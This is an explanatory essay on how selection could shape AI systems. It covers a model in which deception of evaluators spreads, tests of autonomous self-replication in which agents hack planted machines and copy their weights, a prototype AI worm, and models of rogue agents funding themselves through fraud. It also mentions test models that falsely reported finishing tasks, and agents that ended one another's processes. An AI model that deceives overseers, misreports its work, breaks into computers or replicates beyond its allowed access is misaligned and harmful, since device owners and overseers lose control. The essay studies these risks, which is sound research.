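High average fitness also doesn't rule out disaster. Harris shows that the population's expected usefulness settles at the level that goes with maximum fitness if average usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit. The result fails if one bad program could cause unlimited harm. Müller and colleagues make a similar point informally, warning of rare catastrophic failures.

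### When deception pays

Harris then splits fitness into two parts, one from a program's capability and one from its deception of the people who evaluate it. He adds the two together and assumes that successors inherit them independently. With locking and a ceiling on fitness, both parts converge to their highest reachable values.

Suppose programs can be capable or weak, and honest or deceptive, which gives four designs. Each design now only copies itself. Being capable adds 2 to fitness, being weak adds 1, and deceiving the evaluators adds another 0.5. The population starts with 970 weak, honest programs and ten of each other design.

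| Design | Fitness | Share at start | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, honest | 1.0 | 97% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| Weak, deceptive | 1.5 | 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| Capable, honest | 2.0 | 1% | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| Capable, deceptive | 2.5 | 1% | 89.0% | 98.9% |

Capable, honest programs grow to about 15% of the population around the sixth generation, before deceptive ones crowd them out. The average program becomes more capable throughout, so customers would see products improving while deception spread.

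This result depends on deception increasing fitness overall. If evaluators caught and removed more than 20% of the deceptive programs in every generation, the fitness of the capable, deceptive design would drop below 2 and the honest one would win. This is one way to quantify Boudry's claim that developers select against deception. But it is optimistic to assume a fixed detection rate, because the programs that escape detection are the ones that leave descendants. Harris suggests that purely objective criteria might remove the reward for fooling human judges, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

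Every program in Harris's model is domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test, because people control how much each one reproduces. Deception can still evolve in the model, so controlling reproduction is not enough to prevent it. Boudry and Friederich could fairly reply that a deceptive program need not be selfish in their sense, because nothing in the model gives it a wish to survive or spread. Harris doesn't assume such wishes, and treats a program's choice of successor as a mechanical result of its code.

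The model also can't be used to test their suggestion that advanced AI would plan its own evolution and so escape blind selection, because Harris leaves out strategic behaviour. His programs don't communicate, form alliances, or react to one another or to what people do. They also can't merge or reuse parts of other programs, although real developers borrow from one another all the time. And each program has a fixed fitness, so a program can't lose customers because a better one has appeared.

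Müller and colleagues can cite the model to support their claim that breeding may go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how soon a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem. In the model, people set f at every step, and no program can get computing power that they did not allocate. To represent an escape, f would have to depend on a program's own ability to find computers and run copies of itself on them.

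## Can AI systems copy themselves without human help?

An AI system could escape the limits that people set in Harris's model if it could replicate autonomously, meaning it could get copies of itself running on new computers without human help. Researchers have tested models for this ability since 2023. Models can now do most of the necessary steps in simplified tests, but no published experiment has combined all of these steps under realistic conditions.

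### The parts of replication

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran some of the first tests in 2023. It gave four simple agents twelve tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles, and they completed only the easiest. The next year, researchers at Fudan University in China reported that agents running on two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves, in nine of ten trials with one model and five of ten with the other. The agents already had access to the computer they copied themselves onto, so according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, they fell short of METR's standard, which includes earning money to pay for computing power.

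In *RepliBench*, a 2025 study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues worked backward from a successful escape to identify four abilities it would require. They tested these abilities with 86 tasks in 20 families, using simulated banks, cloud companies and people where they could.

| Ability | Example of a test | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Getting resources | Opening an account with a cloud company; passing an identity check | Good with cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; no success at the identity check |
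| Obtaining the weights | Moving a model's weights to another server past security of varying strength | Success against simple security, but trouble with more realistic defences |
| Starting a copy | Setting up a copy on another machine that can then do the same | Mostly poor |
| Keeping it running | Building a system to control a network of machines | Trouble setting up anything robust and lasting |

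The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine families when the researchers used only the hardest versions. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. That success rate may be enough for an agent that can retry freely, but not for one that loses its only foothold after a mistake.

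AISI's *RepliBench* summary explains that the tests are better at ruling out replication than at confirming it. A model that fails at one of the four abilities probably can't replicate, but one that passes every test separately might still fail to combine them. Some models may also have failed at tasks they were able to do. Some reported finishing a task without doing anything, and others identified their environment as a simulation and refused to continue.

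The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). Over two years, the models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60%, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computers. It had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. These figures go up to 2025, and the more recent experiments have used stronger models.

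### Agents that break into other computers

An agent can avoid paying for a computer by taking over somebody else's. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether agents could do this and then install a working copy of themselves, which had to include the weights, the software that runs them and the code that turns the model into an agent. Three open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family succeeded. Copies also broke into other machines and copied themselves there, in a chain of three steps.

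According to the website corsummit, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts in Palisade's test, and an older, larger Qwen model in 6% to 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of those two models, so neither can have copied itself in the test. Their scores measure how well they can break into a computer and install another model there. The 81% in Live in the Future's headline, *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, therefore measures a skill that replication needs, and Qwen3.6-27B's 33% is the better figure for a model copying itself.

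The test conditions also favoured replication. Palisade told the agents to replicate and let them run commands without approval. The target computers had hardware suitable for running AI models and flaws that the researchers had planted (Euronews, 2026). Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

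As with reposted prompts, whether a population of copies grows depends on how many new copies each one makes. An agent with a 33% success rate that finds ten vulnerable machines makes 3.3 copies on average. If only one machine in a hundred is vulnerable, the agent has to examine about 300 machines to make one copy, and each one it examines is another chance for somebody to notice. Palisade's experiment measured the success rate on vulnerable machines but not how common suitable machines are.

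A model's size is another obstacle. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably look suspicious. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Sending it at 100 megabits per second would take about 34 hours, while sending a model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take a little over an hour. The smaller model can spread much more easily than the strongest models, and Palisade's results suggest that it may already be capable enough to do so when the target is easy.

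A separate group, including researchers at the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, built a prototype worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer on its own. According to Clark in *Import AI 467*, the worm runs its AI model on the computers it has infected, so its makers don't have to pay for the computing power. Unlike older worms, whose code is fixed, it can look for a different weakness on each machine. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reports that the researchers kept it in an isolated virtual environment.

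### A model on fifteen TV boxes

Both of those experiments used computers with the powerful chips that AI models usually run on. Such computers are relatively few, and their owners tend to watch them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman, two Anthropic researchers, asked whether an AI system could replicate using cheap household devices. They concluded that small models may be only months away from being able to.

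They first tested whether a useful model can run on such devices. They bought 15 Android TV boxes at about $55 each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion weights, so they split the model across the boxes. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. Willison notes that GLM-5.2 writes about 43,000 tokens per task on one set of benchmark tasks. At the speed of the TV boxes, that would take about 31 hours.

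They also tested whether a small model could get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion weights did so on eight of the nine types they tried. This ability matters because household devices vary so much that a worm with fixed instructions would need a separate set for each kind.

The copying experiment used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall that kept the experiment off the internet. The agent started with a worm on one machine and had to find the others, copy the worm to them and get a working AI model running on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model tested completed the whole cycle. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

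A seemingly modest improvement in accuracy at each step can take a model from usually failing at a long task to usually succeeding. If copying takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all 20 in only 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 82%. This makes Zhou and Freeman's forecast more plausible than the failures of small models might suggest. They expect a small model to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, though they call this a rough estimate.

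However, the forecast is about matching GLM-5.2 in a simplified test. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists two important simplifications, both acknowledged in the study. First, the imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. Second, the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. At its full size, GLM-5.2 would need nearly 380 of the TV boxes just to hold its weights.

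The study therefore hasn't yet shown one model that can both run on cheap devices and manage the copying. A small model ran on the devices, and a large model that could not run on them managed the copying. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator of this kind would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off, but the one in their experiment did have a central point, the server. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

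Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, thought even the cautious version was overstated. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, quotes his complaint that "the experiment was engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines had no passwords.

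The orders are the least serious of these problems, because Zhou and Freeman were testing ability and a person could give a real agent the same orders. The missing passwords matter more, since we can infer little from the result about how many real devices an agent could enter. Some cheap devices are this insecure, but how fast a replicator spreads depends on how many such devices there are and how easily it can find them.

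Saxton ran a much smaller test at home. He put a version of Gemma 3 with one billion weights on the cheap computer that controls part of his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could use. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. His test is only an anecdote, and the model was far smaller than the ones Anthropic used, but it illustrates what a model that fits easily on a single cheap device may be like.

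### Could the copies stay running?

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to double in number over a period of days. If each copy made one more every four days and none were lost, a single copy would become a million in 80 days. But people restart, replace and update their devices, which can remove copies. If 30% of the copies disappeared every four days, the number would grow by a factor of 1.4 in that time instead of 2, reaching about 840 after 80 days. If half disappeared, the number would not grow. No experiment has measured this loss rate, and it may matter more than the speed of copying.

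A replicator could also rent computers rather than take them over. METR's 2024 threat model for rogue replication describes agents that start from released or stolen weights, so they don't have to break out of an AI company. They earn money, for example through online fraud, and use it to buy or rent computing power, which they spread over many places to make it hard to shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to a population of such agents growing until it could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

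That is far from showing that it would happen, and agents could easily earn too little to copy themselves or even keep running. Suppose renting a suitable machine costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day, and a new copy needs a month's rent in advance, about $1,440. An agent that earns $60 a day saves $12 a day and can pay for a new copy after 120 days. One that earns $100 a day can do so after 28 days. One that earns $40 a day can't cover its rent and soon has to shut down.

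A rogue AI agent may not earn enough from honest work to cover its costs. Anyone can legally run the same open-weight model and sell its services, and competition among these sellers would tend to push prices down toward the cost of the hardware. A rogue agent would also have to pay for hiding. It would have an advantage mainly in work that legal sellers won't do, such as fraud, which is also the work most likely to attract the police.

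Banks and cloud companies check their customers' identities, and every model failed the identity check in RepliBench. AISI expected models to improve at this as image generators got better. Cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid some of the checks, and a human accomplice could get past the rest. The agent would then be less autonomous, but it might need the accomplice's help only once.

AI companies and governments could keep rogue agents away from most advanced chips, but METR's concern would remain. A population of agents could survive on a very small share of the world's computing power if its members earned enough to replace the copies that people shut down. It is still unknown whether they could do so. The experiments of 2026 provide evidence about break-ins and installation, but they did not require agents to pay their own running costs or to survive for months while people tried to remove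 them.

### When copies start to vary

A replicator that survived would not necessarily evolve. After twenty doublings, a million copies would have the same weights as the first, so selection would have no variants to act on, as with most computer viruses. Some copies might end up on better devices than others, but their descendants would not inherit that advantage through the weights.

Notes are a more likely source of variation. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's study left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The 84% seems to be the best of several results, so luck may account for some of the rise. Still, if the result is roughly right, later copies inherited something useful their predecessors had learned, with no change to the weights.

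If every copy passes on better notes than it received, the improvement belongs to the Price equation's transmission term, not to natural selection. The same is true of the loosening of licences among open-weight models. Selection begins when some lines have better notes than others and leave more copies as a result. Suppose copying attempts succeed 84% of the time in one line and 45% in another, every copy makes the same number of attempts, and the notes in each line stay unchanged. The first line then leaves 1.87 times as many copies per round, and if the two start at equal size, it outnumbers the second by about 23 to 1 after five rounds.

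Some agents could replicate by copying little more than text. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which a user defines with text files totalling about 50 kilobytes, some 30 million times smaller than the weights of GLM-5.2. Such an agent could spread by copying its files to a new computer and connecting them to a model that somebody else runs. The files are easy to rewrite, so copies would readily vary. But a company that runs the model could close the agent's account, a risk that an agent with its own weights doesn't face.

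The weights could vary too, if a replicator retrained them. This would take far more computing power than running the model, so a network of TV boxes that needs more than a day to write 43,000 tokens is poorly suited to it. A replicator that had taken over more powerful machines might manage some fine-tuning. Zhou and Freeman mention that a worm could also download its weights from a public website at each new machine instead of carrying them along. If some copies chose a newer model and others kept the old one, the population would vary without doing any training itself, because people elsewhere would have produced the variants.

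Selection might then favour smaller models, because they run faster and take less time to transfer, as it favoured shorter RNA in Spiegelman's test tube. But the RNA had an enzyme to copy it. A model that has to find its own machines and set up its own copies couldn't keep replicating if it lost those abilities, unless something else did this work for it, as the server did in Anthropic's experiment.

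## Why would AI systems that replicate compete with humans?

Every running copy of an AI system needs a computer and electricity. If the copies kept doubling, they would eventually need all the computers and electricity within their reach. People need some of the same resources, and others that AI systems could use, such as farmland that could hold solar panels. If the copies varied, those that secured more resources would leave more descendants, so selection would make the population better at taking things that people were using. This is the basic reason to expect competition, and it applies even if the AI systems have nothing against people or don't know that people exist.

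AI systems that replicate could quickly run short of computers. A population that uses 1% of the world's computers and doubles every year would need all of them in less than seven years. If people built 5% more computers each year, that would delay the shortage by only about six months. But if people removed copies as fast as new ones appeared, the population would not grow.

### A model of competition

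The standard model of two competing species dates from the 1920s and bears the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. An ecology textbook chapter, *Direct competition and mutualism*, writes it like this:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

N₁ is the number of people and N₂ is the number of AI copies. The left side of each equation is the rate at which that population changes, and r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per individual if resources were plentiful. α₁₁ measures how much one person slows the growth of the human population by using resources, and α₁₂ measures how much one AI copy slows it. Likewise, α₂₁ and α₂₂ measure how much one person and one copy slow the growth of the AI population.

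In the chapter's sample values, α₁₁ and α₂₂ are 0.010, α₁₂ is 0.005 and α₂₁ is 0.008. Either population alone would level off at 100, in whatever units we count them. Together they settle where both brackets equal zero, at about 83 people and 33 AI copies. They coexist, but there are fewer people than there would be without AI.

Now suppose each AI copy takes more of what people need, so that α₁₂ rises to 0.012. A few AI copies among 100 people can still increase, because their bracket is 1 − 0.008 × 100, or 0.2. But once there are 100 copies, the bracket for a few remaining people is 1 − 0.012 × 100, or −0.2, so the human population falls to zero and the AI population ends at 100.

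Stable coexistence requires each population to limit its own growth more than it limits the other's, which means that α₁₂ must be less than α₂₂, and α₂₁ less than α₁₁. If each limits the other more than itself, either can win, depending on their starting numbers and on how fast each grows. In all other cases, the growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect only how soon the populations reach the outcome. In those cases, AI systems that double every few days would reach it sooner, but whether people survived would depend on how much each copy takes of what people need, compared with what it takes from other copies.

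That comparison is reassuring as long as the two populations need different things, because an AI system's closest competitors are then other AI systems. But the model treats the α values as constants, and NIMBioS's *Interspecific Competition* lists this among the model's unrealistic assumptions. α₁₂ could fall if people built separate power stations for data centres, or rise if selection favoured copies that found uses for things people depend on. The equations also have no term for people deciding to switch the copies off.

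### Which resources do both need?

People need food, water and shelter, but could live without the advanced computer chips that AI systems need. AI systems have no use for food. The clearest overlap is in electricity, but all data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. They also occupy very little land.

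Money could make the overlap much larger, because one resource can be sold to buy another. Suppose a field brings in $2,000 a year from wheat, while solar panels on it would power AI systems that earned $20,000 after all other costs. The owner would have good reason to stop growing food. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials in this way, until many people could not afford necessities even as the economy produced more than ever.

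So far, however, the fields, power stations and chips belong to people and their organisations. When a data centre outbids a factory for electricity, people who want AI are competing with people who want the factory's products. AI systems would themselves become competitors only if they got resources without the owners' consent, for example by breaking into computers, or earned money and decided how to spend it.

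### Why Hendrycks expects selfish systems

Hendrycks argues that selection would push AI systems to compete with humans because it usually favours selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made a lion care for all cubs equally would leave fewer copies. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will swallow them both. Neither lions nor flukes intend to spread their genes.

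He expects something similar in business. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. It may rarely use the extra options, but when it does, it will outperform the other agent, and companies under pressure will copy whatever performs best. Boudry and Friederich's objection that people breed AI systems, whereas nobody bred the lions, applies here too, though Harris's model suggests that breeders can end up with deceptive systems.

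Hendrycks defines "selfish" very broadly. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed has often behaved selfishly by his definition, even if it doesn't know what a human is. A tractor could be selfish by that standard too. The broad definition makes it easier to show that selection will favour selfish AI systems, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming, because people have lived with tractors for a century. The conclusion is much more serious for systems that can resist people's attempts to change or remove them.

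Selection has also produced much cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it might protect people. One is reciprocity, in which an individual helps another that is likely to return the favour, or helps to earn a good reputation. He thinks AI systems would reciprocate only while people had something to offer, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens can do little for them in return.

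Group selection favours traits that help a group outcompete others. But a group of people and AI systems would have an advantage over a group of AI systems alone only if the people contributed something. Group selection can also make relations between groups worse. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop but can be merciless to other troops.

Hendrycks argues that kin selection would not lead AI systems to help people. He notes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. His conclusion is right, but relatedness in Hamilton's rule depends on sharing the helping trait, not on overall similarity. A person doesn't carry an AI system's disposition to help people, so helping a person doesn't directly spread that disposition. It could spread indirectly if people responded by making more copies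 of helpful systems.

He also doubts that more intelligent systems would spare people for moral reasons. A system that aimed to maximise total pleasure might replace people with digital minds that would need less space and energy to be happy.

### Cooperation among identical copies

Kin selection could make AI systems very cooperative with one another. For a trait stored in a model's weights, the relatedness (r) between two exact copies is 1, provided that other models in the population lack the trait. If one copy gives up its computer so that two more can run elsewhere, the number of copies gained (b) is 2 and the number lost (c) is 1. Because rb is greater than c, a disposition to make this sacrifice will spread under Hamilton's rule.

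Copies of this kind might behave like workers in a termite colony, putting little effort into fighting one another and so competing more effectively with everyone else. Hendrycks counts a copy's sacrifice for the others as selfish, because it spreads the information they share. A bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish in the same sense, because it protects relatives that carry its genes.

However, identical weights don't guarantee cooperation. If the disposition to help is in an agent's notes rather than its weights, and the agents wrote their notes separately, relatedness for that trait may be close to zero. Crowding can also cancel the benefit of helping. If every computer nearby is full, a copy that helps its neighbour to multiply may only cause the neighbour's offspring to displace other copies of the same model.

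Hamilton's rule describes what selection would favour over many generations, but today's models have mostly not been selected for how many copies they leave. That may be why the Mythos 5 agents ended one another's processes despite having identical weights.

### Does a successful replicator have to do harm?

Being good at spreading is different from being good at killing. Wolves evolved to catch deer and other prey, and they rarely attack people. A virus spreads by getting into new hosts, so a host's death is usually a side effect and often hinders the spread. But a stronger competitor can wipe out a species without much hostility toward it. People were not bred to kill wolves, but they wiped them out across much of Europe, largely because wolves ate livestock.

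Parasites can evolve to become milder. In 1950, the Australian government released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years, strains that killed between 70% and 95% had become the most common. Mosquitoes carried the virus from the sores of living rabbits, so a strain that killed in under two weeks had less time to spread than one that took three or four weeks. The mildest strains also spread less well than the intermediate ones, because mosquitoes picked up less virus from the rabbits' sores.

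The same reasoning applies to a computer worm that runs an AI model. Suppose an aggressive worm takes over nearly all of a device's processing power and makes one copy a day, but the owner notices and wipes the device after two days, so the worm makes only two copies. A gentler worm that makes one copy every four days but goes unnoticed for 40 days makes ten, so selection favours it.

But selection favours mildness only while it helps a replicator spread. Australian rabbits evolved resistance, and a mild virus then spread poorly among them. When researchers tested viruses collected in the 1990s on laboratory rabbits, which lacked this resistance, many were again extremely lethal, and some caused the immune system to collapse. Better defences could similarly favour aggressive worms. If scanning software removed every worm within five days, the gentle worm would make 1.25 copies on average,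 while the aggressive one would still make two.

A parasite benefits from a living host only because it needs one. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about culture. Harmful ideologies have spread widely, but one that destroyed the communities that believed in it tended to disappear too. If AI systems can carry and spread an ideology themselves, it no longer needs human believers. AI systems that could keep their own computers running would not need people either. A worm on somebody's laptop gains from leaving the laptop usable, but these systems would gain nothing from leaving enough electricity for people.

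### People as customers and owners

AI systems need people for now. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this objection to Hendrycks in a 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wrote that people copy and recommend the systems that please them, so AI will evolve to please people, at least for a while. He added that people can offer AI systems the kind of contract that employers use to get good work from employees, and can stop investing in systems that shirk. Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions from verbal arguments, and asked for a formal model that included these two ideas.

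Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, supply a model that takes up the first of them. Each AI copy either helps people, which costs it a fraction c of its resources, or spends everything on replicating. People try to reward the helpful copies. If people reward a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, selection favours copies that always help whenever

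rB ≥ c

Here r is 2s − 1, and B is the size of the reward as a fraction of what an unhelpful copy normally earns. The formula resembles Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. If helping lowers a copy's earnings by 10% and s is 0.9, then r is 0.8 and B must be at least 12.5%. If people reward copies at random, r is zero and no reward is large enough to offset that loss.

Helpfulness can survive in the model even without regular rewards. Copies of one model share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can bring them all down, and people may then choose to restore the ones that helped them. Helping works like an insurance premium. With p as the chance of such a failure in each AI generation, selection favours helping in this fraction of cases:

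f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

If the formula gives a negative number, f is 0, and if it gives more than 1, f is 1. h_A is the AI systems' ability to restore themselves, and h_H is people's ability to restore them. If p is 5%, c is 10% and s is 0.98, systems that can't restore themselves will help 48% of the time. If their ability is a fifth of people's, they will help 28% of the time. Once it reaches about half of people's, they stop helping, even though people are still as good at recognising which copies deserve to be restored.

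The protection can also fail on the human side. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, and everyone gains from the result, so people may leave the checking to others. In the model, selection among humans then eliminates those who do the checking. That last step is hard to take literally, since a government can pay inspectors out of taxes whether or not people inherit a tendency to check, but the temptation to free-ride is real.

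Even when selection favours some helpfulness, AI systems may not help enough to prevent the human population from declining. Lo and Zhao ran one version of their simulation 1,000 times from the same starting point, with AI systems that could restore themselves. In 52% of the runs, the systems were helping enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. The outcome of the other runs depended on the timing of random failures. AI systems that couldn't restore themselves could not drive people to extinction, because their own numbers collapsed as the human population declined.

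The model only partly meets Cowen's request. It assumes that AI copies harm people whenever they aren't helping, and that the harm grows with the number of copies. It doesn't derive this harm from the copies' use of energy or land, so it can't establish whether replicating AI systems would compete with people at all. It does show that people's position as customers depends on being able to recognise good behaviour and still having something the systems need.

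### Would trade protect people?

Economists also reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 10 programs or 20 translations an hour, while a person can write a tenth of a program or two translations. The system gives up half a program for every translation it writes, while the person gives up only a twentieth of a program. Both gain if the person translates and the system gives them, say, a fifth of a program for each translation.

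*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reports that the economics writer Noah Smith uses this principle to argue that most people could keep well-paid jobs, because the total amount of AI is limited. Smith allows one exception, which is that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might be profitable to starve people to run more AI.

In the example, the AI system can do the person's hour of work in six minutes, so it won't pay more for that hour than six minutes of its own time is worth. If AI is scarce and an hour of it is worth $500, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If anyone can run another copy for $1 an hour, the person can earn at most ten cents an hour. Trade at that wage still benefits both sides, but the person can't earn enough to live on.

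Working horses were in this position. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. People stopped breeding them because tractors and lorries did the same work for less than the cost of keeping a horse, and the number fell without anyone attacking them. Unlike people, horses couldn't vote or own land or shares. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Mohseni also discusses, argues that people could live on income from what they own, provided that AI systems and people accept the same laws.

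Mohseni examines when a deal could leave people at least as well off as they were before AI, if the AI systems don't care about them. In his model, the two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of the stock to match their old standard of living, and that this fifth is enough to keep human labour and institutions going. If AI systems would be half as productive without people, they do better to accept four-fifths of the stock and keep human help than to take everything and lose it. At 90% as productive, they do better to take everything.

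Even when a good deal exists, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and if they failed, people might be worse off than if AI had never existed, for example because they had lost land or energy to it. People could still threaten enough harm to matter, but Mohseni assumes that these threats will weaken as AI becomes more capable. He cites an opposing view from Matthew Barnett, who argues that AI systems that no longer need people also have less reason to harm them. Barnett's argument applies to deliberate attacks, but it is less reassuring if the systems want the resources that people are using.

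### Merger and mutual dependence

The Lotka-Volterra equations can also describe two populations that help each other grow, which is the case when α₁₂ and α₂₁ are both negative. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) finds that stronger reciprocal ties leave all parties better off, at least in a simplified, linear version of its model.

Organisms that live together have sometimes merged into one. The cells of animals and plants descend from a union of two kinds of microbe, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. The biologist Paul Rainey thinks that people and AI could undergo a similar transition. Rainey (2023) warned that self-replicating AI might spread uncontrollably and deplete the earth's resources, and proposed this transition as an alternative. If every child received a copy of its parents' personal AI systems, including what those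 systems had learned about keeping a person healthy and successful, families would pass on person and AI together, and selection could act on the pair.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) adds two other routes. AI systems that replicate independently could form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their hosts. Alternatively, central AI systems that don't reproduce could change which people have children, though this alone would not create a new kind of individual. Rainey also gives a precedent for something that arises within a lineage, then evolves separately and harms it. A facial cancer in Tasmanian devils began in one animal's cells and now spreads from devil to devil as a lineage of its own.

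Inheritance within families looks like a weak basis for a merger. Parents would pass on their AI systems about once every 30 years, while the companies that supply the software change it many times a year. The differences between two families' systems might soon depend more on which company each family had chosen than on what the parents had taught the systems. In the Price equation's terms, changes in transmission would far outweigh the effects of selection.

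AI agents could let businesses reproduce much faster. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt suggests that a company of people and AI agents could copy its agents, including their knowledge of how to run the business, and hire new people to work with them. The new company would resemble its parent, and companies that earned too little would not be copied. The analysis is preliminary, but it requires little beyond agents that can retain a firm's know-how. Rainey expects that such companies would select and keep employees who complied with the AI systems' routines.

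Merger would not necessarily be good for people. When microbes merged to form the first complex cells, one partner's descendants became the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the other's became mitochondria, which lost most of their genes. Rainey warns that people could become the subordinate partner, and that having created AI would not protect them. A merger would end competition only if neither side could reproduce alone. Mitochondria can't leave the cell and multiply elsewhere, but an AI system could be part of a family or a company and still have copies running in many other places. Its interests would then only partly match those of its human partners.

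### Harm without a hostile replicator

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever copied itself or sought power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't function without people. About 60% of US income goes to workers, who spend it on what they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. If AI did this work more cheaply, these reasons to look after people would weaken.

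Competition still drives the process, but between organisations. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that lets AI make faster decisions, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. Each decision can be sensible for whoever makes it. The result might be a rich society in which people live comfortably but control very little, or one in which they can't afford land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

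The argument depends on much less than the case for competition with replicators, since it could hold even if AI systems were obedient and people decided whether to make each copy. But it does require that AI replace human labour very widely and that people fail to prevent the consequences. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds that failure implausible. He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and that societies in them slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people who expected to lose their livelihoods would organise, and that the resulting conflict could stop or redirect the adoption of AI.

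Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the problem and tried to coordinate, companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to influence politics and culture, making resistance harder. People could coordinate while companies gain this influence, so the outcome may depend on when people act. Strikes, for example, are a powerful threat while the economy needs workers, but they would lose much of that power once AI had replaced those workers.

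## What could keep selection from favouring replication?

Natural selection stops if any one of Lewontin's three conditions (variation, inheritance and differences in fitness) disappears, so people who wanted to act early could target any of them. Developers can't eliminate variation or inheritance, because they improve models by changing them and keeping the changes that work. Most proposals therefore either limit variation and inheritance or try to control which variants get copied.

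### Fewer variants

Copying errors are the easiest source of variation to remove. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint, or hash, of a file and its copy, and discard the copy if the hashes differ. With a common type of hash, 256 bits long, a damaged copy has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching by accident. Even if computers had made a trillion damaged copies every second since the universe began, the chance that any would have passed the check is less than 1 in 10⁴⁷. By contrast, a human child typically has several dozen new mutations.

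Accidental errors would therefore produce almost no variation for selection to act on. But most variation in AI comes from people and systems that change models on purpose, and anyone who fine-tunes a model can calculate a new hash. Exact copying also preserves the differences that already exist. If one of two models copies itself more readily, error checks help it to spread, because all of its copies keep that tendency. In Harris's model, the locked copies guarantee that the fittest designs take over.

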